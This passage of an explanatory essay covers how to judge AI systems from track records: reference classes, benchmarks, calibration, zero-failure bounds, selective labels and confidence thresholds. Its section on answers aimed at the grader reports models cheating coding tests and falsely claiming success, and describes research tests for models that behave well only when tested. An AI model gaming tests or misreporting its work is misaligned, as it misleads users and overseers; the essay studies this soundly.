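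This is a sensible way to look for a class, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity and how wide a range of questions to include. For example, they must decide whether a question about the same drugs in an older patient is closer than one about related drugs in a patient of the same age. If the range is too narrow, a faulty method can look reliable, as with the person who multiplies by adding. If it is too wide, it includes too many unusual cases, such as the overturned buses.

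### Benchmarks as reference classes

A buyer who picks a system from a league table is using a very wide reference class. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single capability index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported how they and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard.

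The size of that gap is uncertain, because such tests are small. The previous month's round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and with so few, a couple of tasks can shift the average by several points. In that round, the two models' predecessors both scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tests also use Epoch's own work, which includes designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and a law firm might find the order reversed. But the results show that two models can tie on a general index and differ on the work that a particular organisation wants done.

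Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such differences. Benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI systems rather than performance against people, and they tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test, as schools prepare students for the SAT. This training makes a benchmark weaker evidence even about tasks that look just like it, because the developer has not prepared the model for the buyer's tasks.

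Splitting an index by subject helps a little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A software company that used the overall ranking would have picked the model that scored lower in its own field.

The fields a benchmark covers matter too. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They left out government to concentrate on fields where they expect AI to matter most. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a ministry that wants to sort letters would learn almost nothing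 from the overall score. It would do better to have people label a few hundred of its own letters and test the models on those.

### Choosing a class by how well it predicts

Courts have long had to argue about reference classes, for instance when the value of a damaged house depends on which other houses count as comparable. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) proposes treating the choice of reference class as a choice between models, which statisticians already know how to make. Each way of dividing past cases into groups amounts to a simple model that predicts the same rate for everyone in a group. Model selection theory compares how well such models predict and generally penalises complexity. Without a penalty, the finest division would always be chosen, because extra groups never worsen the fit to past data.

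Under the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure, an additional group is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the results that occurred. For the 10,000 drug questions, a single error rate of 3% gives a log-likelihood of about −1,347. Separate rates for routine and unusual questions give about −1,018, a gain of 329, so the split is clearly worth making.

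Suppose the same questions are instead divided by weekday, with 64 errors among the 2,000 asked on Tuesdays and 236 among the 8,000 asked on other days. The error rates are 3.2% and 2.95%, and the split raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.2. The split therefore fails the criterion, and Tuesday's questions can share a record with the rest.

Cheng presents the proposal as a framework in which litigants can offer and contest statistical evidence. This suits a dispute because a court can compare the classes the parties suggest without searching for the best possible one. A hospital and an AI provider could argue in the same way. If the provider quotes its error rate for all drug questions and the hospital suspects that questions about infants are different, they can test whether a separate rate for infants predicts the errors better.

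The method can mislead people who try too many splits. With large samples, a single useless split passes the Akaike criterion about 16% of the time, so an analyst who tries twenty should expect about three to pass. The method also helps only with recorded features. If nobody recorded the patients' kidney function, no statistical criterion can show that it matters.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng with an example from AI research. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Franklin draws on feature selection, a family of methods for finding which attributes of a case bear on the outcome. These methods might show that party predicts pacifism better than religion does, or that both matter. But we would still need data on other Quaker Republicans, or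 an assumption in place of that data, to learn how the two combine.

### When two models disagree

Roth and Tolbert consider a model that gives a probability for every case, rather than asking about a single case. The model might estimate each patient's chance of returning to hospital, or the chance that an AI system's answer to each question is right. Anyone with enough outcomes can check the averages of these probabilities, though not the individual probabilities.

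Let *f*(*e*) be the model's probability for case *e*, and let *F*(*e*) be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is consistent with a reference class *S*, within a tolerance ε, if

|average of *f*(*e*) over *S* − average of *F*(*e*) over *S*| ≤ ε.

A model that gives every answer to the drug questions a 97% chance of being right is consistent with the accuracy across all questions. But 97% is 2 points too low for routine questions and 18 points too high for unusual ones, so with a tolerance of 5 points the model fails on the unusual class.

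A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class in a chosen collection, including classes that overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a model can always be built. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of classes, but faster as the rarest class gets rarer. The builder looks for a class on which the model fails and shifts the model's probabilities there by the size of the gap. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the class's share of all cases times the square of the gap. Lowering the 97% to 79% for unusual questions improves the score by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003.

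Multicalibration removes the need to pick one class, but it does not always lead to one answer. Two models can be calibrated on every class anyone has thought to check and still assign very different probabilities to many of the same people. Roth and Tolbert observe that the people on whom the models disagree form a new class to check.

Suppose a hospital has two models, A and B, that predict which of 10,000 discharged patients will return within twelve weeks. For 800 of them, A gives a much higher probability than B, averaging 40% against B's 20%. The hospital follows these 800 patients and finds that 176 (22%) return, so A's average was 18 points too high and B's was 2 points too low. Because the two averages were 20 points apart, at least one had to be wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the outcome.

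Roth and Tolbert had earlier developed this idea with Scott Weinstein into a procedure called Reconcile:

1. Find the cases on which the models differ by more than ε. Stop if these are less than a share ε of all cases.
2. Separate the cases where A is higher from those where B is higher, and take the larger group. (Left together, the differences could cancel out in the averages.)
3. Compare each model's average for that group with the actual outcomes. At least one model will be wrong by more than ε/2.
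4. Shift that model's probabilities for the group to close the gap, then go back to the first step.

The procedure must end, because each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and the score cannot fall below zero. The corrected models are also more accurate than the originals, so a hospital has no reason to prefer the old ones.

Roth and Tolbert give an example with two models whose Brier scores are at most 0.1. They want the models to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence that the procedure will achieve this. The number of rounds scales as 0.1/0.05³, or 800, which a computer can run in seconds. The required number of cases with known outcomes scales as √0.1 × ln 20/0.05^3.5, or about 34,000. Neither number grows with the complexity of the models or the amount of information about each patient.

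Both figures leave out constant factors. The guaranteed minimum improvement per round is 0.05³/8, and at that rate two models could need 12,800 rounds. Extra rounds cost almost nothing, but extra cases with known outcomes can be expensive, so a hospital should treat 34,000 as a rough guide. Loosening the target reduces both figures far more than any refinement of the formula would. Agreement within 0.10 on 90% of cases requires 100 rounds and about 3,000 cases.

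Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that models trained in the ordinary way often disagree. But their result means that an organisation with enough data never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally accurate models that would treat many people differently.

### What remains for one person

Roth and Tolbert do not claim to have solved the problem for an individual patient. Their target allows the models to differ by more than 0.05 on one case in twenty, and the patient may be one of those. Even where the models agree, both can be wrong. If both give every drug answer a 97% chance of being right, Reconcile would stop at once and the weakness on unusual questions would stay hidden. To find it, someone has to suspect that infants are different and check that class.

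The corrections also apply to groups. After the hospital adjusts model A, its average prediction for the 800 patients matches the 22% who returned. One of the 800 may live alone, and another may live with a daughter who is a nurse. If no model uses that information, both could fairly complain that the figure comes from people unlike them. Adding these details to the record would help with future patients, but each of these two would then belong to a smaller class, and other differences might still matter.

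People can often avoid choosing a reference class, because all the plausible ones lead to the same decision. If a right answer saves $10 and a wrong one loses $100, as in the earlier example, acting on the AI's answer saves money on average as long as the error rate is below about 9%. A pharmacist who cannot decide whether to apply the 1% error rate for routine questions or the 3% rate for all questions can act on the answer in both cases. For a question about ibuprofen for an infant, the plausible rates are 1% and 21%, one below the threshold and one above it. No record yet shows which is closer to the true rate, so the pharmacist should look up the answer elsewhere.

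## How much a record can prove

The hospital could build the missing record by collecting questions about ibuprofen for infants and looking up the answer to each. The pharmacist can justify acting on the system's answers if fewer than about 9% are wrong. If the system gets 32 such questions right in a row, it meets the usual statistical standard, because a system that was wrong 9% of the time would get all 32 right less than 5% of the time.

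### A record with no errors

The same reasoning gives a limit for a clean record of any length. If a system's error rate is *p* and the cases are independent of one another, it gets *n* cases right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases, all answered correctly | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
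|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Utah has used 250 cases as a threshold for medical AI. If the system makes no errors in those cases, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1.2%. A system that is wrong once in 200 answers would pass such a test 29% of the time. Showing at the same confidence that a system makes at most one error in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 cases if there is one error.

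A system with an error rate above the limit would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system's error rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on what else the assessor knows about the system.

Larger records that contain errors can show the error rate quite precisely. The 300 errors in 10,000 drug questions put the long-run rate between about 2.7% and 3.3%. Sample size becomes a problem when the claimed rate is very low or the reference class is narrow, as it is for questions about ibuprofen and infants.

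The cases also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor words 300 questions in ten ways each, and the system always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong. If it answers all 3,000 correctly, they count as only 300 correct answers, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study weaker dependence, in which one failure makes the next more or less likely.

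### What earlier evidence adds

The 3/*n* rule uses only the test results. An assessor may also know, for example, that the developer's methods have produced reliable systems before. To include this knowledge, the assessor can use Bayesian statistics, stating how probable each possible error rate seemed before the test (the "prior") and updating those probabilities with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every error rate, and when a record contains few or no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

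*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that requires much less from the assessor. It can start from a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal of one error in 10,000. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

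Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior gives a 90% chance to a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance to a rate just above one in 1,000. The odds that the system is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each clean case multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, so they reach 19 to 1 after about 830 cases instead of 3,000. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the system needs about 5,700 clean cases.

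The saving depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues would base that figure partly on how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, proved safe after long use. Few new language models have enough comparable predecessors for that. The method also can't support a claim that the error rate is lower than the design goal, however much testing is done, because the assessor has said nothing about how far below the goal the rate might be.

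### Failure rates too low to test

Auditing a few thousand everyday answers is tedious but possible. Testing alone, however, cannot establish the much lower failure rates that people expect of aircraft. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

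Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the required testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one case a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing might be enough. Many AI systems fit this description. A pharmacist may ask a model one question a day, and the model can answer it in seconds. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right. At ten minutes per answer, 3,000 cases take 500 hours of professional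 work. Showing an error rate below one in a million would take three million cases and 500,000 hours, or about 250 years for one full-time auditor.

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind, for driverless cars, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance.

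Prior confidence makes a large difference to the 275 million miles. By Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. A death can wipe out this advantage, because the least favourable prior is then one in which a safe car would almost never kill anyone, so one death counts heavily against the car's being safe. In an example with one death and a stricter target, the 90% assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all death rates as equally likely. A researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list message, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

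Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The distance is therefore within reach, but it would support the claim only if nobody had died and the cars had stayed essentially the same throughout. Measuring the rate of more common failures takes far less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

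### When experts decide what counts as right

All of these calculations assume that auditors can tell right answers from wrong ones. They often compare the system's answers with those of experts and count agreement as success, as Yorke did with human coders. Suppose experts are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a system agrees with them on 92%. The system's real accuracy could be as low as 82%, if the experts were right in every disagreement, or as high as 98%, if the system was right in every one. A perfect system would agree with the experts only 90% of the time, so it would score lower than one that copied their mistakes.

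Collecting more cases does not help. With 100,000 comparisons, the auditor would know the 92% very precisely and the accuracy no better than before.

Agreement is even weaker evidence if developers trained the system to win human approval. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the errors left after such training will be those human judges tend to miss. An auditor with the same blind spots would miss them too, so the record would overstate the system's reliability.

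Where possible, auditors should use a standard that does not depend on opinion, such as a biopsy result instead of a radiologist's reading. If only expert opinion is available, the experts can at least answer before they see the system's output, and auditors can report how often the experts disagree with one another. If two experts give the same answer only 85% of the time, 95% agreement between the system and one of them may mostly show that the system has learned that expert's habits.

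### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some errors never reach the record because people use the system's answers to decide which cases to check. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to have cancer, and biopsies confirm it in 80 of them. If the hospital examines nobody else, it will record 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. But if 20 of the 900 unflagged patients also have cancer, the system has missed a fifth of the cancers, and none of those errors appears in the record.

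Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their examples is bail, where courts can observe reoffending only among the defendants whom judges release. An analyst cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in court that is not in the file.

One solution uses differences between judges. If judges receive similar cases, an analyst can start with everyone the most lenient judge released. The algorithm then picks people from this group to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst compares how many of the people it would still release offended with how many of those the stricter judge released did. This works only for release rates up to the most lenient judge's. A hospital can more simply follow up a random sample of the patients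 the system did not flag.

Preventive action can also hide whether an answer was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers can use sensor data to simulate what would have happened otherwise, but their judgment of the monitor then depends on the simulation.

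Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that count errors without separating them by type. A monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions may have braked four times for nothing or missed four dangers. An assessor who doesn't know which might make a pessimistic guess to be careful, but Salako and Muhammad prove that a guess that looks cautious can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For drug questions, auditors should therefore count wrong "safe" answers separately from wrong "unsafe" ones.

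### Leaked questions and selected results

A test overstates a system's accuracy if the system was trained on the questions. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a language model's training text, along with their answers. If the model gets all 300 right and 80% of the rest, it scores 86%, though a user with a new question should expect 80%. Testers call this contamination. They can avoid it by writing questions after the model's training ended, or by keeping the test private.

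Using a test to choose a system causes a milder form of the same problem. Grote and colleagues explain that test data gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if nobody has used it to pick the model. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and each version would be right 80% of the time in the long run. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score a little over 82%. The developer would need to test the versions on new questions to find out that the winner is no better than the others.

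Providers can also mislead buyers with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. A system with a 1% error rate has only an 8% chance of getting 250 cases right in a row, but a provider that runs ten such tests has a 57% chance of at least one perfect result. If it publishes only that result, buyers will calculate an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, which the full results do not support. Buyers should therefore ask providers to announce their tests in advance and report all of them.

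Incident reports can't establish an error rate unless they also include how much the system was used. Assuming that somebody noticed every error, twelve known errors in a year would be a rate of 1.2% if the system gave 1,000 answers, or 0.0012% if it gave a million. Pan and colleagues therefore refuse to calculate rates from incident reports that omit usage. California's reports on driverless-car tests give both the distance each company drove and how often its cars left autonomous mode, so anyone can work out a rate per mile.

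### Answers aimed at the grader

People cause all of the flaws described so far, but a system can also distort its own record if it has learned to produce whatever its graders reward. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and impossible tasks are unusual. But when such cheating succeeds, an automatic grader records a right answer even though the user gets a program that does not work.

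In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt suggests giving a model an easy way to earn a high score by doing something its developers would not want, then checking whether it does so. This test may miss a model that works out which tests people might run and behaves well on all of them. For that case, Greenblatt suggests misleading the model about the tests and checking whether its behaviour changes.

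These tests can reveal the tendency, but they do not measure how much it has inflated a given record. The best protection is to audit a random sample of answers from ordinary use, selected after the system has given them. If nothing marks a case as a test, the system has no basis for treating it differently.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Every track record consists of questions that somebody could eventually settle. People also want to ask AI systems questions that may never be settled, such as whether a research programme is worth pursuing or which strategy a government should follow. Auditing more checkable questions makes the record longer but doesn't add any questions of this kind.

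In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers an extreme case. People might one day leave AI systems to do nearly all the work of making later AI systems safe, including the strategic decisions. Much of this work would be as hard to check as to do, so reviewing a project that would take people several years might itself take years. Greenblatt sets aside the danger that a system deliberately behaves well only during tests, which would need a separate solution, and suggests several kinds of evidence:

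- **Similar fields that people can judge.** Testers could keep a well-explored field, such as string theory, out of a model's training data and see whether the model makes progress in it. They could also use research that its authors never published.
- **Trial runs of the real work.** A trial could last a fifth as long as the full project, so testers would only have to assume that good performance continues over five times that length.
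- **Deliberately weak supervision.** Developers could train a model with graders who can judge only short or simple tasks, then use better graders to see how it does on harder ones. Repeating this at several levels would show how quickly performance falls as tasks move beyond what the trainers could check.
- **Forecasting.** Testers could ask a model that was never trained to forecast to predict events whose outcomes they already know and it does not. Good forecasting needs some of the same judgement as strategy, but it is much easier to score.

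Greenblatt expects such tests to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide "high levels of assurance". People may know too little about a field to judge even the trial runs, and a model that developers have repeatedly adjusted to pass the tests may have learned only to pass them.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. They argued in May 2026 that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to deceive. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people consistently misjudge in the same direction. Physicists, for example, long believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but wrongly judging a powerful AI system to be safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone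 discovered the mistake.

People may not be able to combine many uncertain findings correctly. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such assumptions, and nobody can count past outcomes to find out how often they are wrong.

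This is a strong objection to giving such an assessment a precise probability. It does not show how common undetected errors are, and it is weaker for work where mistakes do limited damage and people can learn from them.

### Questions that time will settle

One reply is that many answers are hard to check only at first. Nobody can tell today whether a strategy memo is right, but in six months some of its predictions will have come true or failed. People who use a piece of software will find out whether it works. A deployer can save the system's answers, set a date for reviewing each one, and build a track record from the results.

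Much ordinary professional work can be checked by waiting to see how the answers turn out. But this is slow, and providers replace their models often enough that the results may describe a system no longer in use. Outcomes also depend on luck, so a deployer needs many of them to learn much. Some questions stay open for years, such as whether a line of safety research is worth pursuing. The work that most worries Greenblatt is mostly of this kind.

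Developers can also train a system to flag uncertain answers, so that people know which ones need more time. But they can only train and test this on questions with known answers, which leaves the same problem of judging whether the flags are as reliable on other questions.

### Evidence that could bridge the gap

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and other people cannot. Researchers could have non-experts grade a system's answers and compare their verdicts with the experts'. If non-experts approve 95% of the answers and experts find only 80% correct, the non-experts' approval rate overstates accuracy by 15 points. This gap gives a rough idea of how far answers beyond experts' own competence might mislead them, though the gap there could be larger. Researchers could also test a model on findings from research finished after its training ended, since they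 know the results and the model wasn't trained on them.

Auditors could also test the extrapolation. Suppose they sort questions by how long an answer takes to check, and find that the system is right on 97% of those that take a minute and 96% of those that take an hour. They predict 95% for questions that take a day, write the prediction down, and only then check a sample. A result of 94% would give them some reason to trust a similar prediction for questions that take a month, while a result of 80% would show that accuracy on questions that are quick to check was a poor guide to accuracy on slower ones.

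At some point, a system's predictions can no longer be checked. An untested prediction is more believable if earlier predictions succeeded and there is a reason to expect the system to work the same way where its answers can't be checked. If a system answers every drug question by consulting the same maintained database, there is such a reason for a new pair of drugs that the database covers. That reason doesn't extend to whether the hospital should change its prescribing policy, so the 3% error rate from the drug questions should not be applied there.

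## Using confidence scores to decide which answers to accept

A hospital whose questions do resemble the audited ones can still accept only the answers most likely to be right and pass the rest to a pharmacist. Researchers call this selective prediction, and passing a case to a person or another procedure is a referral. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide.

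The hospital needs a score for each answer, such as the system's stated confidence. It then works from past answers:

1. Auditors establish which past answers were right and note the score each one had at the time.
2. They sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For each possible threshold, they count the answers at or above it and the errors among them.
4. The hospital chooses a threshold from these counts and fixes it in advance.
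5. From then on, it accepts every new answer that reaches the threshold and refers every other one.

Two figures describe the result. The answer rate is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and the accepted-answer error rate is the share of wrong answers among those. (Technical papers usually call them coverage and selective risk.) Suppose the 10,000 drug questions, with their 300 errors, came with scores from 0 to 100:

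| Accept scores of at least | Answer rate | Errors accepted | Accepted-answer error rate | Error rate among the answers this step adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50% | 15 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 90 | 75% | 40 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 90% | 90 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 300 | 3.0% | 21.0% |

These figures form a curve when the error rate among accepted answers is plotted against the answer rate. The curve rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, it would be a flat line at 3%.

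Buyers who compare two systems need to look at how accurate each is when both answer the same share of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second gives far more right answers but also makes far more errors. This doesn't show which model is better at spotting its own mistakes, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

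### Where to put the threshold

Chow's rule sets the threshold by comparing costs. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *r* the cost of a review and *C* the cost of a wrong answer, and assume for now that a review always finds the right answer. Accepting the answer costs *pC* on average, while reviewing it costs *r* whether it was right or wrong. Accepting is therefore cheaper when *pC* is less than *r*, which means when

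*p* < *r*/*C*.

Suppose a review costs $40 in pharmacist time and a wrong answer costs $2,000. The hospital should accept an answer without review if its chance of being wrong is below 40/2,000, or 2%. It should therefore accept answers to routine questions, which have an error rate of 1%, and review answers to unusual ones, which have an error rate of 21%.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
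|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 10,000 answers | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Review all 10,000 answers | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Accept routine, review unusual | $180,000 | $40,000 | $220,000 |

Using the scores lowers the cost further. If the hospital accepts answers that score 90 or more, it pays $80,000 for 40 errors and $100,000 for 2,500 reviews, or $180,000 in all. Lowering the threshold to 80 would add $100,000 in errors and save only $60,000 in reviews, because 3.3% of the 1,500 answers between 80 and 90 were wrong. The error rate for all accepted answers would still be only 1%, because that average includes thousands of easy answers that the hospital would accept anyway. The hospital should therefore judge a threshold by the error rate of the answers just above it.

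Further referrals also remove fewer errors each. Referring the 1,000 lowest-scoring answers removes 210 errors, and referring the next 1,500 removes only 50. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general result behind this, which is also due to Chow. Under the best possible rule, the slope of the curve of errors against referrals equals the threshold.

The costs can vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule that allows for this. For example, if a wrong answer about an infant costs $20,000, the limit for such questions drops to 0.2%.

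Reviewers also make mistakes. If the pharmacist gets one reviewed question in a hundred wrong, each review costs $40 plus 1% of $2,000, or $60. Reviewing everything then costs $600,000, no less than reviewing nothing, and reviewing only the unusual questions costs $240,000. The limit for accepting an answer increases by the reviewer's error rate, in this case from 2% to 3%. If the pharmacist got 19% of the unusual questions wrong, reviewing them would not be worthwhile, because the limit would equal the system's 21% error rate on them.

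*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general threshold, (*w*ᵣ − *w*꜀)/(*w*ₑ − *w*꜀), where *w*ᵣ, *w*꜀ and *w*ₑ are the costs of a referral, a right answer and a wrong answer. With costs of $60, $0 and $2,000, the threshold is the same 3%.

### A score only has to sort

Nobody knows the exact chance that each answer is wrong, but Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of a threshold that chance falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that someone who knows a probability is above the threshold gains nothing by learning how far above. Estimates that are far off can still be a problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly with them.

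The hospital can count how often answers in each range of scores were right. It doesn't have to believe that an answer with a score of 92 has a 92% chance of being right, or any other particular chance. In the example, answers with scores between 90 and 95 were right 99% of the time, and the threshold would work equally well if the system had labelled those answers "B" instead of scoring them.

The counts describe groups, so the choice of reference class still matters. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 top-scoring answers concerned infants and included 10 of the 15 errors. Those 200 answers would have an error rate of 5%, so the hospital should refer such questions despite their high scores.

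The counts also depend partly on luck, especially if the hospital tries many thresholds and keeps the best. Dong and Shinnou therefore judge each threshold by an upper limit on its error rate instead of the observed rate (*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, 2026). If 15 of 5,000 answers are wrong, the observed rate is 0.3%, but the 95% upper limit is nearly 0.5%.

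Calibration is different from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated system may give every answer the same confidence, which doesn't help in choosing which ones to refer. A badly calibrated system might give 60% to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one, and accepting only answers above 58% would then exclude all its errors.

The usual measure of how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

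*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in an experiment with the open model Qwen3-14B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was true. The probability it gave to the word "True" served as the score. The researchers then recalibrated the scores using 500 other marked answers. The Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the AUROC stayed at 0.779 because recalibration changed the scores' values without changing how they ranked the answers.

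Recalibration still affected which answers the system gave, because Terven and colleagues kept the same thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On average, the answer rate fell from 71.0% to 20.2%, and the error rate among accepted answers fell from 35.7% to 23.0%. Raising the thresholds on the original scores would have produced the same result.

To get a better curve, Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's marked answers. It sorted right answers from wrong ones better, raising the AUROC to 0.852. The system then answered more questions (30.9%) with a lower error rate (14.5%). On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the same selector accepted only 9.5% of answers, and 43.0% of those were wrong. Under the researchers' scoring rule, the system would have scored slightly higher there by refusing every question. Part of that shortfall came from the automatic grader marking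 some right answers wrong, but correcting the mistakes the researchers found did not produce a clear gain over refusing.

### How well language-model signals sort

Besides a language model's stated confidence, a score could come from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or from how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Developers can also train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from the language model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

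Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared agreement with a probe in four open models, using three sets of questions, two of them medical. They measured agreement by semantic entropy. The model answers a question several times, a program groups the answers that mean the same, and the entropy is high if the answers are spread over many groups and zero if they all agree. On general-knowledge questions, the AUROCs were:

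| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

No signal was best for every model, so a deployer cannot choose one from a general ranking. The two signals often caught different errors, and combining them usually worked better than using entropy alone. This improvement was not reliable on the hardest medical questions. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

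The probability of the words takes less computation to obtain, since it needs no extra answers, but it tends to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues compared signals across three models and three sets of questions, withholding the same share of answers each time. About 59% of the answers withheld for low word probability were wrong, compared with about 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

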